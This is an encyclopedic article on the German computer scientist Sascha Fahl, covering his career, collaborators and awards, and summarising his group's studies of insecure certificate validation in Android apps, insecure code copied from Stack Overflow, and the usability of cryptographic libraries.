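# Sascha Fahl: career and research on developers and software security

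## Career, collaborators and honours

Sascha Fahl is a German computer scientist who studies how people cause and prevent security failures in computer systems. He is a full professor at Leibniz University Hannover and a tenured faculty member of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a national research centre in Saarbrücken. His field is usable security, the study of whether people can and do use security mechanisms correctly, and he is best known for his work on software developers.

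An everyday example of usable security is the warning a web browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. The visitor has to decide whether to continue, usually without knowing what a certificate is. If such warnings often appear for harmless reasons, such as a wrong clock on the visitor's computer, people learn to click past them, including the ones that matter. A researcher might test whether different wording changes what people do, or look for ways to show fewer false warnings.

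Developer-centred security applies the same kind of research to the people who write software. Suppose a programmer's app will not connect to a test server. She searches for the error message, finds a few lines of code on a forum that make the error go away, and pastes them in. If those lines work by switching off the check of the server's identity, an attacker can intercept the connection of anyone who installs the app. The users have done nothing wrong and have no way to notice. Developers are worth studying in their own right because one developer's mistake can reach every user of a program.

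In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *A Holistic Approach to Human Factors in Cybersecurity*, Fahl describes his research as covering end users, developers and the operators who run computer systems. For end users, he lists work on secure messaging, security indicators and authentication. For developers, he lists better documentation, tools and APIs (the functions through which a programmer uses a library or platform), and for operators, better ways to configure their systems. While Fahl was at Ruhr-Universität Bochum, his group combined IT security techniques with qualitative and quantitative methods from psychology and the social sciences, according to the university's press release *The Human Factor in IT Security*.

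### Posts

Fahl studied computer science at Philipps University Marburg. His earliest paper listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is from 2011. It presents TrustBox, a security architecture for preventing data breaches, and he wrote it with Matthias Schmidt, Roland Schwarzkopf and the Marburg professor Bernd Freisleben. He then moved to Leibniz University Hannover for his doctoral research. His subject shifted quickly, and three of his eight papers from 2012 have the word "usable" in the title.

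He also worked as a researcher at Fraunhofer FKIE in Bonn, an applied research institute for communication and information processing, though his biographies give no dates. In 2015, according to CISPA, he was a software engineering intern with Google's Chrome security team in Mountain View, California. He and eight co-authors then published a paper in 2017 on the root causes of certificate errors in Chrome. Hannover awarded him the doctorate in 2016 for a thesis on ecological validity, or how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in real life.

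From 2016 to 2017 Fahl led an independent research group at CISPA, then a centre at Saarland University. He returned to Hannover in 2017 as a deputy professor (*Vertretungsprofessor*), temporarily filling a vacant chair. Some biographies say he headed the university's information security institute that year, which is compatible with the deputy post. He was a professor at Ruhr University Bochum from 2018 to 2019 and has been a professor in Hannover since 2019. CISPA made him tenured faculty in 2021.

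CISPA's website is inconsistent about where Fahl worked in 2018–2019. According to the German version of its short biography, he has headed the chair for usable security and privacy in Hannover since April 2018. The English version gives the same chair and date but doesn't name a university. In both languages, the list of his posts directly below the biography gives Bochum for 2018–2019 and Hannover only from 2019.

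The evidence from 2018 supports the list. In a press release issued before a prize ceremony on 29 May 2018, Bochum introduced Fahl as head of the research group Usable Security and Privacy at the university's Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security. KrimDok's library authority record, *Fahl, Sascha 1985-*, lists him as professor of Usable Security and Privacy in Bochum's faculty of electrical engineering and information technology from April 2018, and cites the November 2018 version of his Bochum home page. So the chair of April 2018 was in Bochum. The error probably arose when someone updated an older text. "Since April 2018" was correct while he stayed in Bochum, but the German version seems to have attached that date to his next university.

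Fahl holds a joint position at Leibniz University Hannover and CISPA, one of the national research centres in Germany's Helmholtz Association. His research team, TeamUSEC, is both an independent group at CISPA and a group at the university. At the university, he holds a W3 professorship, the highest grade in Germany, and leads the Empirical Information Security group in the Institute of IT-Security, according to his profile at L3S, a research centre in Hannover. CISPA's main site is in Saarbrücken, but it lists his office in Hannover. The two institutions also have a joint Leibniz-CISPA Center for Industrial Security, according to idw, a German science news service.

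Fahl kept a connection to Ruhr University Bochum after he left. CASA, the university's large, publicly funded computer security research cluster, lists him on its page *Sascha Fahl* as a member of its usability research hub from 2019 to 2025.

### Collaborators

Fahl published 20 conference papers between 2012 and 2015, all co-written with Matthew Smith. Marian Harbach, also a doctoral student in Hannover, co-wrote 14 of them, including all 13 from 2012 and 2013. They covered subjects including encrypted Facebook messages, the wording of warnings and the acceptance of national identity cards, and they included the studies of encrypted connections in Android apps that established Fahl's reputation. Fahl was first author of ten of the 17 papers from 2012 to 2014, and Harbach of six.

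Smith probably supervised Fahl's doctorate, but neither Fahl's official biographies nor dblp's entry for his thesis names a supervisor. The two wrote papers together, and Smith was first examiner of Harbach's thesis, according to the title page of *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures* (Harbach, 2014). After 2016, dblp lists only one joint paper by Smith and Fahl, a 2021 study of Germany's Covid-19 contact-tracing app.

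Yasemin Acar first appears as Fahl's co-author in 2013, on a paper about the ecological validity of a password study. By 2016 she was his most frequent collaborator. She co-wrote 15 of his 17 conference papers from 2016 to 2018, Michael Backes nine and Michelle Mazurek six. SoS-VO, a website for research on the science of security, published biographies of the group in 2017. Acar was then working on her doctorate in Hannover. Backes held the chair for information security and cryptography at Saarland University and was about to become founding director of CISPA in its new form as a Helmholtz centre. Mazurek, an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, studied how people make decisions about security and privacy. Christian Stransky, a doctoral student in Saarbrücken, was building a tool that other researchers could use to study developers. The group carried out most of the experiments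 on where developers find code and advice.

Backes's last joint paper with Fahl in dblp is from 2021. In September 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported Backes's departure from CISPA, after the results of a special audit of the centre. The audit also started a debate in Germany about research security, which *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (2026) covered the following month.

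Since Fahl returned to Hannover, his main collaborators have been members of his own group. Dominik Wermke began to publish with him in 2017, Nicolas Huaman in 2018 and Jan Klemmer in 2022, and 14 of Fahl's 20 conference papers from 2021 to 2023 have at least one of the three as an author. Sabrina Amft, Sandra Höltervennhoff and Juliane Schmüser are also frequent co-authors, and Klemmer led the group's study of AI assistants in software development. Acar continued to work with Fahl after she moved to posts elsewhere, and she co-wrote 19 of the same 20 papers. Her web page, *Yasemin Acar*, gives her current position as professor of computer science at Paderborn University.

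In dblp's record, whose latest entry dates from July 2025, Fahl is not the first author of any conference paper after 2014, and his name usually appears last or close to it. Computer scientists in this field tend to list the person who did most of the work first and the head of the group last. Younger, less well-known researchers therefore did much of the work on the later papers.

### Prizes and paper awards

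Fahl has received three honours in his own name. The earliest is a Google Faculty Research Award, from a programme that funded research by university academics. His 2023 biography gives the year as 2016 but not the project or the amount.

The other two came in 2018, both for his work on the role of people in IT security. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of university research, gave him the Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize, an annual award for early-career researchers that was worth 20,000 euros. As examples of the work behind it, Bochum's press release mentions an analysis of how browsers could avoid superfluous certificate warnings and research on how to write documentation so that developers can build a secure product with simple means. The prize therefore recognised his work on end users as well as developers.

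In October of the same year, the company Merck and the business monthly *manager magazin* gave him their Curious Mind Research Award, worth 7,500 euros. The Horst Görtz Institute's notice *Curious Mind Research Award 2018* describes it as an award for rising stars in German science whose work has potential for technological and industrial innovation.

Fahl shared the remaining awards, which were for papers, with his co-authors. The first came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, which holds a yearly competition for the best scientific paper on cybersecurity. "You Get Where You're Looking For", by Acar, Backes, Fahl, Doowon Kim, Mazurek and Stransky, was the sole winner of the fifth competition, which was for papers published in 2016 and drew 38 nominations. The paper reports a laboratory experiment on how a programmer's choice of reference material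 affects the security of the code. NSA (2017) lists the criteria as scientific merit, significance and the quality of the reporting. According to SoS-VO, the reviewers valued the controlled design, which isolated the effect of the information source, and a description of the method thorough enough for others to repeat the study.

Fahl's biography lists this award under 2016, the year the paper appeared, but the ceremony took place on 27 October 2017. One of the expert reviewers was Angela Sasse, then at University College London, who began publishing with Fahl in 2022. The award came from the NSA, and Fahl had been first author of a 2014 paper on protecting app stores against powerful attackers, titled "Hey, NSA: Stay Away from my Market!"

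Two awards came from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. In 2021, one of its two Best Student Paper Awards went to "They Would do Better if They Worked Together", a study of problems between password managers and websites. The symposium's *Awards* (2021) lists the authors as Huaman, Amft, Marten Oltrogge, Acar and Fahl.

"Committed to Trust" won a Distinguished Paper Award in 2022. For this study, Wermke, Noah Wöhler, Klemmer, Marcel Fourné, Acar and Fahl interviewed 27 founders, maintainers and contributors of open-source projects about how their projects handle security and decide whom to trust. Anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to open-source code, so a stranger can offer a project code with a deliberate flaw in it. According to CASA's *Security in Openness*, few of the interviewees had experienced such an incident. Many had seen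 suspicious contributions, but most of these were so poor that they were easy to spot. Projects often based their trust in contributors on their earlier work, because members of a large project may know each other only by username. About half of the interviewees had written guidance for contributors, and they disagreed about how useful it was.

Theobald (2022), in *Security of open source software*, an article for CISPA, quotes Wermke as saying that smaller projects do not seem to deal with security and trust incidents until one happens. Wermke had first wanted to measure the security of open-source projects directly, but the team found that there was not yet enough data and interviewed 27 people instead. With that number, the study can show the range of practices but not how common each one is. Wermke added that no blanket verdict on the safety of open-source software is possible.

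The Distinguished Paper Award of 2022 is the most recent honour in Fahl's 2023 biography, and neither CISPA nor L3S lists a later one.

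## Doctoral work on encrypted connections in Android apps

The Android studies that established Fahl's reputation concern SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt an internet connection. SSL is the older name, and the early papers use it throughout. Encryption alone does not protect anyone, because an app can hold a perfectly encrypted conversation with the wrong computer. Before the app sends anything, the server therefore presents a certificate, a small file that ties a server's name to a cryptographic key. Certificate validation consists of four basic checks:

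- The name in the certificate matches the server the app meant to reach.
- The issuer is on the phone's list of trusted certificate authorities, the organisations that confirm who controls a name.
- The issuer's digital signature is genuine, so nobody has forged or altered the certificate.
- The certificate has not expired.

Suppose a woman in a café logs in to her bank through an app while her phone is connected to an attacker's Wi-Fi hotspot, which has the same name as the café's network. When the app tries to reach the bank, the attacker's laptop responds with a fake certificate in the bank's name. No certificate authority has signed it, so a correct app refuses the connection. An app that accepts every certificate sets up an encrypted connection to the laptop and sends her password through it. The laptop passes everything on to the real bank, so the login works and she notices nothing.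 This man-in-the-middle attack lets the attacker read the traffic and change it, for instance by replacing the account number in a transfer.

Other apps check who issued the certificate but accept it for any hostname. They reject a certificate the attacker made himself, but he can obtain a genuine one for a domain he owns and present that, with the same result.

### The 2012 study

In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Fahl, Harbach, Thomas Muders, Lars Baumgärtner, Freisleben and Smith measured how common these two mistakes were. Cryptographers conventionally call an eavesdropper Eve and an attacker who interferes with the traffic Mallory.

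The team downloaded 13,500 popular free apps from Google's store and wrote a tool, MalloDroid, that inspects an app's code without running it. It checks the app's permissions, the web addresses in its code and whether they use HTTPS (web traffic over SSL/TLS), and any code that replaces Android's own certificate validation. Android's default validation was sound, so the danger came from code that developers had added. MalloDroid found potentially vulnerable code in 1,074 apps, which was 8.0% of the sample and 17.0% of the apps that contained an HTTPS address. Of the flagged apps, 790 accepted every certificate and 284 accepted every hostname.

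The researchers then attacked 100 of the 1,074 apps by hand. They installed the apps on a Samsung phone and connected it to their own Wi-Fi access point. A proxy on that network presented either a self-signed certificate, which no certificate authority had issued, or a trusted certificate for an unrelated domain name. The attack succeeded against 41 apps. The team captured login details for PayPal, American Express, Facebook, email and bank accounts. They also tampered with the virus definitions that an antivirus app downloaded, which let them make it remove any app on the phone, including itself. Together the 41 vulnerable apps had between 39.5 and 185 million installs. The range is wide because the store published only an install bracket for each app.

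The researchers chose the 100 most downloaded flagged apps from five categories where they expected sensitive data (finance, business, communication, social and tools). Because this was not a random sample, the 41% success rate can't be applied to the other 974 flagged apps, let alone to Android apps in general. It is also unclear whether the selection raised or lowered the figure. Popular finance apps may come from more careful developers, but they are also more likely to send sensitive data.

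In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, Jon Oberheide, a researcher at Duo Security, raised the more basic objection that flawed code in an app may never run. Many developers, he pointed out, have an option that disables certificate validation while they are debugging, and "that code path won't be taken when the app is running for real". The same article made the mistake he was warning against by reporting all 1,074 apps as attackable.

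In the manual audit, the attack worked on the released versions of 41 apps. For the other 59, either the flawed code never ran or the testers never reached the part of the app that used it. So at least 41 of the 13,500 apps were open to these attacks, and the true number could be far higher.

The paper also included an online survey of 754 Android users, who answered it in their phone's browser. Half received the questionnaire over HTTPS and half over plain HTTP, and the researchers asked them whether the connection was protected. Of the 754 users, 378 answered incorrectly, about as many as random guessing would produce. These users could check the browser's address bar, but most apps show no sign of whether a connection is secure, so users could hardly be expected to notice the developers' mistakes.

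### What developers gave as the causes

The 2012 paper offered only guesses about why developers had written such code. In the follow-up, *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues first examined whether the problem was specific to Android. Apple reviews apps more strictly before admitting them to its store, so the team manually attacked 1,009 popular free iPhone apps. Of the 697 that sent SSL traffic, 98 (14%) leaked sensitive information. All 98 were successfully attacked while running, so Oberheide's objection does not apply to this figure. Of the apps that resisted the attack, 312 displayed a warning, but only 58 of these mentioned a certificate problem. Others told the user, for example, that the password was wrong.

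The researchers then wrote to the 78 developers of 82 vulnerable Android and iPhone apps. Half replied, and 14 agreed to an interview. Many of those who declined mentioned their legal departments.

Five of the 14 had switched off validation during development because their test servers used self-signed certificates, and had forgotten to switch it back on. This bears directly on Oberheide's point, because it shows that some debugging code does run in real use. Three of the five saw at once that they had a serious problem, but the other two did not. One of those two had recorded his app's traffic with Wireshark, a network analysis program, found it properly encrypted and concluded that nothing was wrong. His test checked for eavesdropping, but the danger was an attacker at the other end of the encrypted connection.

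Other developers had used self-signed certificates in the finished product, one because certificates from an authority cost money and others because their customers wanted self-signed ones. Another developer's app accepted every certificate because some users' blogs had self-signed ones and Android offered no ready-made warning to show those users. This put all of the app's users at risk. Several iPhone developers had relied on a popular library or framework without knowing that it turned off certificate validation.

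Copied code was another cause. Fahl and colleagues found threads about self-signed certificates and SSL error messages on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The answers mostly explained how to disable the checks, without mentioning the danger. These threads had more than 30,000 views, while the threads they found on certificate pinning, which limits an app to specific certificates or issuers, had fewer than 600.

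Three months after being warned about the flaw, only 21 of the 78 developers had a fixed app in the store. The paper counts the remaining 73.1% as unfixed, although six of those apps were no longer available. Nine of the 14 interviewed developers had repaired their apps, compared with 12 of the other 64. Personal help probably made a difference, but people who agree to discuss a security flaw with researchers are also more likely to fix it. One company needed two attempts to repair its banking app, even after the researchers had sent it the code.

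### The proposal to move validation into the platform

Martin Georgiev and colleagues, who had found similar flaws in non-browser software in 2012, wanted clearer programming interfaces and wanted developers to test more and set every security option explicitly. Fahl and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that developers should have less to do with certificates. In their view, most developers are not security experts and just want the connection to work, so neither education nor a simpler library would be enough.

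Their alternative was to make certificate validation a service of the operating system. An app would no longer contain validation code, and its developer would only fill in a few settings in the manifest, the file that describes an app to Android. The team built a working version with these parts:

- Android validates every certificate and hostname, and ignores an app's attempts to replace the checks.
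- A developer can turn validation off for one app on her own test phone. If she forgets to turn it on again, users' phones are unaffected.
- Pinning takes a line or two in the manifest. It also makes a self-signed certificate safe to use, because the app then accepts that certificate and no other.
- If validation fails, the app refuses to connect. The developer may choose a standard warning instead, but cannot hide the problem from the user.

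To find out whether the settings would cover what developers needed, the researchers went back to the 13,500 apps and classified all 3,464 pieces of custom validation code in them. Of these, 3,098 accepted every certificate and 263 checked only the expiry date, so 97% of the customisations made the app less secure. The new system offered the few useful ones, such as pinning and logging, as settings. Enforcing validation would also have broken few apps, because 97.1% of the servers that the 1,074 vulnerable apps contacted had valid certificates, so most developers had disabled a check that their own servers would have passed.

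This is good evidence that the design was technically feasible, but the evidence that developers would use it well is weaker. The 14 interviewees liked the idea, but they were judging a description of it, and most had just accepted the researchers' help. The team also tried the system on some novice programmers, who found the tasks so easy that the researchers saw no point in a larger trial. How developers would treat such settings in their daily work remained unknown until Android introduced something similar.

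### Ecological validity and the dissertation

Fahl also studied the problem of ecological validity, the gap between what people do in a study and what they do in real life. Password researchers, for example, often ask volunteers to invent a password for an imaginary account. Volunteers may type anything because they have nothing to protect, or try unusually hard because someone is watching.

Researchers usually can't tell whether participants in a password study behave as they do in real life, because they don't know the participants' real passwords. In *On the Ecological Validity of a Password Study* (2013), Fahl, Harbach, Acar and Smith compared the passwords that 645 participants created in a study with the ones they used for their university accounts. Some took part online and others in a laboratory, and only some were told beforehand that the study was about passwords. About 30% did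 not behave as they did in real life. Password studies can therefore be informative, but a researcher who treats every answer as realistic will be wrong about a sizeable minority. The result comes from a single university's accounts, and the share could be different where people care more or less about what the password protects.

Fahl's dissertation, *On the importance of ecologically valid usable security research for end users* (2016), extends the concern about ecological validity to people who work in IT. Realistic conditions are arguably harder to create for them, because a programmer in a laboratory has no customer, release date or old code to maintain. The 2013 interviews suggest that such pressures caused many of the mistakes. The Android studies largely avoided the problem of realism by examining apps that developers had already released, but it arose in the group's later experiments,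 in which programmers wrote code for the researchers.

Data from real use has the same advantage in research on end users. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017), on which Fahl was fourth author, analysed more than 300 million certificate errors that volunteers encountered during normal browsing in Chrome. More than half resulted from problems with the user's own device or network, such as a wrong clock, rather than from a badly configured server.

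### Android apps revisited in 2021

By the time Fahl's group returned to Android, Google had made several changes to how apps handle connections. Android 7, released in August 2016, introduced the Network Security Configuration, a settings file in which developers can set up pinning, additional certificates and debugging options without writing code. Android 7 also stopped apps from accepting certificates that users had installed, unless the developer allowed it. Android 9, released in 2018, blocked unencrypted HTTP by default. In 2016 and 2017, Google announced that Google Play would block apps with unsafe validation code.

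The settings file is close to what Fahl and his co-authors proposed in 2013, except that Android continued to allow custom validation code, which they had wanted to make ineffective. A developer can still paste in the old accept-everything code, and in some cases it overrides the settings file.

For *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues collected 1,335,322 free apps updated since Android 7. Of these, 99,212 had a custom settings file, and 88.87% of those files made the app less secure than the default settings would have.

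That number describes only the developers who chose to change something, since just about 7% of the apps had such a file. Most of the downgrades allowed unencrypted HTTP again, which is a different mistake from accepting a false certificate but even easier to exploit, because an attacker only has to listen. Separately, 174,369 apps built for Android 9 or later allowed HTTP for all servers through an older option in the manifest.

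Permission to use HTTP is harmless if the app sends nothing important, so the researchers tested two sets of 20 apps by hand. Of the 20 chosen at random, 13 sent user data over HTTP. Much of this data was for advertising and tracking, but a smart-home app and a school app also sent usernames and passwords. Of the 20 chosen because they probably handled sensitive data, 11 used HTTP, and all 11 sent login information over it.

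In 8,935 apps, developers had unnecessarily allowed HTTP for servers that also offered a valid HTTPS connection. Copying again explains some of these cases. The instructions for MoPub, an advertising library, told developers to allow HTTP everywhere, and 1,609 apps contained a passage copied from them, with the placeholder address example.com still in it.

Pinning remained rare even after Android made it much easier. In 2013, seven of the ten developers who accepted the researchers' help had chosen pinning, and they said they could not have managed it alone. Yet only 663 apps, 0.67% of those with a settings file, used the new option, so most developers probably either don't know about pinning or see no reason to bother. Those who tried still made errors. Some invented a meaningless backup pin to silence a warning from their programming tool. In 1,310 apps, the developer had entered a full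 web address instead of the server name Android requires, and Android ignored the setting without an error message.

The debugging option worked better. In 10,085 apps, developers used the section of the file that Android reserves for debugging, which has no effect in a published app. The team found 41 apps in which the developer had put a traffic-inspection tool's certificate in the ordinary settings, where it stayed active after release. Some developers still forgot to remove their test settings, a problem developers had described in 2013, but many now put those settings in the debugging section.

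Oltrogge and colleagues also tested Google's promise to block unsafe code on Google Play. They posed as a well-meaning developer and submitted 18 versions of an app with flawed certificate handling, including one that accepted every certificate and used the most common name for such code in 2012. Google Play blocked two. One ignored certificate errors in an embedded web page, and the other contained an old version of a crash-reporting library. When the researchers hid the first flaw behind a debugging switch, the app was accepted. They removed the accepted apps immediately, before anyone had installed them. Publicly available analysis tools would have caught the flaws, so the researchers recommended that Google adopt such tools.

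Finally, they ran one of these tools, CryptoGuard, on 15,000 randomly chosen apps. It flagged 5,511 of them (36.7%) for code that accepted bad certificates or wrong hostnames. Oberheide's 2012 objection fully applies, because CryptoGuard does not check whether the code ever runs, and this time they did not manually audit the flagged apps. The rise from 8.0% to 36.7% does not mean that Android apps had become worse, because the 2012 team used a different tool on popular apps, and CryptoGuard's count includes flawed code in third-party libraries that an app may never call.

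## Experiments on where developers find code and advice

In 2013, Fahl and his co-authors found that developers sometimes broke certificate validation by copying code or by relying on a library they did not understand. Acar, Fahl and Mazurek argued more broadly in a 2016 research agenda, *You are not your Developer, either*, that researchers should test developers' tools and documentation on developers, just as they test consumer software on consumers. The title adapts "you are not your user", a reminder to designers that other people don't think as they do. Specialists make many of the security tools and manuals that programmers rely on, but few programmers are security experts. For example, an encryption library may ask for a "mode of operation", which is a routine choice for a cryptographer, but someone building a shopping app will probably choose whichever mode clears the error message.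 Mazurek (2019) made the same case for software testers and system administrators in *Usable Security Beyond End Users*.

Such research was rare. In *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), Mannat Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues searched the proceedings of 14 conferences from 2008 to 2018 and found 557 papers that directly studied people. Only 48 (8.6%) were about experts, a group that included everyone who builds or runs computer systems, so even fewer were about software developers. The search left out workshops, where some of the early work may have appeared.

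### Reference material and secure code

*You Get Where You're Looking For*, the 2016 paper that later won the NSA's award, tested whether the reference material developers use affects the security of their code. The team first surveyed 295 developers with apps on Google Play. Search engines and Stack Overflow were their main sources for most problems. In a magazine article about the study, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) wrote that most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption did so the same way they would look up any other programming question.

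For the laboratory experiment, the researchers recruited 54 people with some Android experience around Washington, DC, and in two German university towns. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow and a third only two books about Android. The fourth could use the books and anything on the web. Everyone received a half-finished app for tracking how much time its user spends in different places, and had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks:

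- Switch the app's connection to HTTPS, although the server's certificate had the wrong name on it. The insecure shortcut was to accept any certificate.
- Store a username and password on the phone. In an insecure solution, other apps could read them.
- Open one of the app's functions to other apps by the same developer. In an insecure solution, any app could use it.
- Make a button dial a support number. Some solutions needed permission to make calls, although an app can open the dialler with the number filled in without it.

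The instructions did not mention security, because developers rarely think about it while trying to get something to work. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure solution to every task. They scored whether the code worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

| Source | Tasks solved with working code | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) |
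| Books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Free choice | just over half | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) |

Participants who used Stack Overflow were significantly more likely to get their code working than those who used the documentation, but their code was significantly less likely to be secure. A Stack Overflow thread starts from a problem someone had and often contains code that solves it. Participants who had only documentation or books could often explain what a secure solution required but couldn't write it. Some in the Stack Overflow group found plenty of code but no explanation of it. Participants visited 41 threads relevant to the tasks, and 20 of these contained ready-to-use code. In ten of the 20, all of the code was insecure, and only three of those ten included any mention of the danger.

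The percentages make the documentation look more helpful than it was. The groups were almost equal in size, and the documentation and Stack Overflow groups each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 working but insecure solutions, compared with three in the documentation group, whose members more often failed to finish. In a laboratory, an unfinished task is safer than an insecure solution, but a developer with a deadline can't leave the task unfinished and will probably look somewhere else for help.

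Everyone in the free-choice group began with a Google search and opened at least one page of the official documentation, and all but one also visited Stack Overflow. They made more visits to the documentation, but often pasted in code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Their scores fell between those of the documentation and Stack Overflow groups. Only one of them used a book, although the book group had produced the most secure solutions. Acar and colleagues therefore recommended that writers of official documentation study the questions people ask on Stack Overflow and add secure examples that answer them.

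### Stack Overflow code in published apps

The experiment could not measure how much insecure code from Stack Overflow reaches real users. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, with Fahl as last author, searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for such code.

They downloaded every post on the site and picked out 3,834 different snippets of Android code that used a security library. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of them by hand as secure or insecure. The team used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learned which words and symbols tend to appear in insecure code, and ran it on the whole collection, where it classified 1,161 snippets as insecure. In its best test run, 65 of the 72 snippets it flagged were insecure by the reviewers' standard, and it missed 19 other insecure ones.

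Because published apps do not include their original source code, the researchers converted both snippets and apps into graphs of how data passes from one instruction to the next. They counted a match if the graphs were at least 91% similar and the app also contained the snippet's fixed values and its calls to security functions. This method recognises a copy even if a developer has renamed the variables.

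Code in 196,403 apps, or 15% of the total, matched at least one insecure snippet. Most of these apps, 180,388, matched a single snippet, the accept-every-certificate code seen in the 2012 study. All the other insecure snippets together matched code in 43,941 apps (3.4%). The most common insecure snippet for encrypting data matched code in 18,000 apps. It used ECB, a mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext and so leaves patterns visible.

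The evidence that developers copied code from Stack Overflow is weakest for the most important snippet. It accepts every certificate because its methods are empty, so there were no instructions to compare. The researchers recognised it by its method names, but these are the same in any Android app that replaces the certificate check. An app would match whether its developer had copied the code from Stack Overflow, copied it from a blog or written it without help. Nearly all the apps with insecure SSL/TLS code matched a snippet from a question, while only about one in eight matched one from an answer. People usually post code in a question because they already have it and it isn't working, so some of this code was probably circulating before it reached the site.

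Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that the code in the apps and on Stack Overflow could have come from a third source. They thought this unlikely, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps. That fits copying from the site, but code that solves a common problem would be popular both on the site and in apps even without copying between them.

A match also does not prove that an attacker could exploit the app. The flawed code may never run, as Oberheide objected in 2012, or it may protect nothing of value. The 2017 paper reports no manual attacks like those in the 2012 study. The paper is much better evidence of how common insecure code was than of where the code came from or how much harm it did.

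The researchers also examined whether readers' comments on Stack Overflow discouraged copying. Snippets with a security warning in the comments turned up in more apps than those without one, probably because popular snippets have more readers to copy them and to notice their flaws. Still, the result suggests that a comment below the code is a poor safeguard. The team was developing a browser plug-in that would mark insecure snippets on any website. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021), a later study without Fahl, investigated whether changing the order of search results could steer developers towards secure examples.

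### Simple libraries with poor documentation

Cryptographers had designed several libraries to give developers fewer chances to make mistakes, but no one had tested whether ordinary programmers wrote more secure code with them. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues compared five Python libraries. Three of them, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, were advertised as easy to use. The other two were PyCrypto, the most popular, and M2Crypto, which is based on the older OpenSSL. PyCrypto requires developers to choose the encryption algorithm, key size and mode, while Keyczar chooses them automatically.

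The team emailed Python programmers whose addresses they had found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each participant worked in a web browser with one of the five libraries. Some were given symmetric tasks, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. They had to create a key, store it in a password-protected file and encrypt a text. Others were given asymmetric tasks, in which a public key encrypts and a private key decrypts, and also had to validate a certificate. The researchers asked participants to imagine an app for volunteers who collect evidence of abuses such as child labour, and whose phones might fall into hostile hands. In all, 256 participants finished with usable results.

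Simple interfaces helped with security. Of the 23 working solutions that participants wrote with Keyczar, 18 were secure. In the statistical model, the odds that a working solution was secure were about 25 times as high with Keyczar as with PyCrypto, and also much higher with cryptography.io and PyNaCl.

But the odds of getting Keyczar to work were a tenth of those for PyCrypto. Keyczar's documentation was an 11-page report that had a few abbreviated examples and didn't explain how to create a key from within a program. One participant drew the message "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad" in text characters. Participants found PyCrypto easier to use, despite its more complicated interface, because its documentation was better. A developer who gives up on Keyczar may well switch to PyCrypto and lose the protection of Keyczar's safe choices.

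Another problem was that PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into an encryption key, which requires a deliberately slow method to make guessing difficult. Of the 29 PyNaCl participants with symmetric tasks, 17 improvised an insecure method. Eleven PyCrypto participants protected their key with DES, an outdated cipher, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow threads containing insecure code as their sources.

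The libraries differed in both interface and documentation, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The researchers pointed to cryptography.io, which has a simple layer called "recipes" and a complicated one called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. Its users did well on the symmetric tasks, which mostly needed recipes, and badly on the asymmetric ones, which needed hazmat. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because every asymmetric error the paper lists for cryptography.io came from certificate validation, a task that nobody solved securely with any library. Better evidence against hazmat is that ten cryptography.io users failed to add a fresh random value to the password in the symmetric task of storing a key.

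Uneven dropout rates also complicate the results. Of the 311 people who agreed to take part and received PyCrypto, 65 produced usable results, compared with 37 of the 309 who received Keyczar. Those who persisted with Keyczar may have been unusually careful or skilled, which would make the library look more secure than it is and raise its already poor score for working code.

After the tasks, participants judged whether their own code was secure. In 78 of 396 working solutions (20%), they wrongly believed it was. These developers had no reason to look for help, however good the documentation was.

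### Warnings inside the library

A warning can reach developers who don't know they have made a mistake. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues modified PyCrypto to display a warning whenever a program used an insecure option, such as the broken cipher RC4. The warning appeared in the console, the text window where programmers see their program's output. It identified the problem and the line of code, described the possible consequences, offered secure code to use instead, and explained how to turn the warning off.

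An online experiment with 53 experienced Python developers tested a library whose warnings gave advice about insecure code. Of the developers who received the advice, 73% fixed their insecure code. The warnings had no significant effect on how usable participants found the library. Earlier researchers had put similar advice in plug-ins that developers have to install in particular code editors. A warning inside the library reaches everyone who updates it, whatever editor they use.

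The 73% comes from a small experiment in which the warning was new to everyone. One session cannot show whether developers would come to ignore it, as browser users do with frequent warnings. Gorski and colleagues argued that false alarms would not be a problem, because RC4 is insecure even for someone who needs it to support an old system. The warnings also covered hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. It is less clear that the argument holds for these, because a programmer may use an outdated hash function to find duplicate files, where security doesn't matter.

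The team followed guidelines for end users when designing the warning, but kept the programming terms that such guidelines advise against. A follow-up, *Listen to Developers* (2020), applied the agenda paper's argument to the group's own work. It criticised earlier designs, including this one, for leaving out developers' views, and set out to improve the warnings with developers' help.

### Who takes part, and how realistic the tasks are

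The participants in these experiments were not typical professional developers. In the 2016 laboratory experiment, 89% were students. The 14 participants who were working or had recently worked as programmers solved an average of 2.8 of the four tasks, compared with 2.1 for the others. Their working code was secure only slightly more often (69%, compared with 66%). This suggests that students may be acceptable substitutes for professionals in security studies, but with 14 professionals spread over four groups, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

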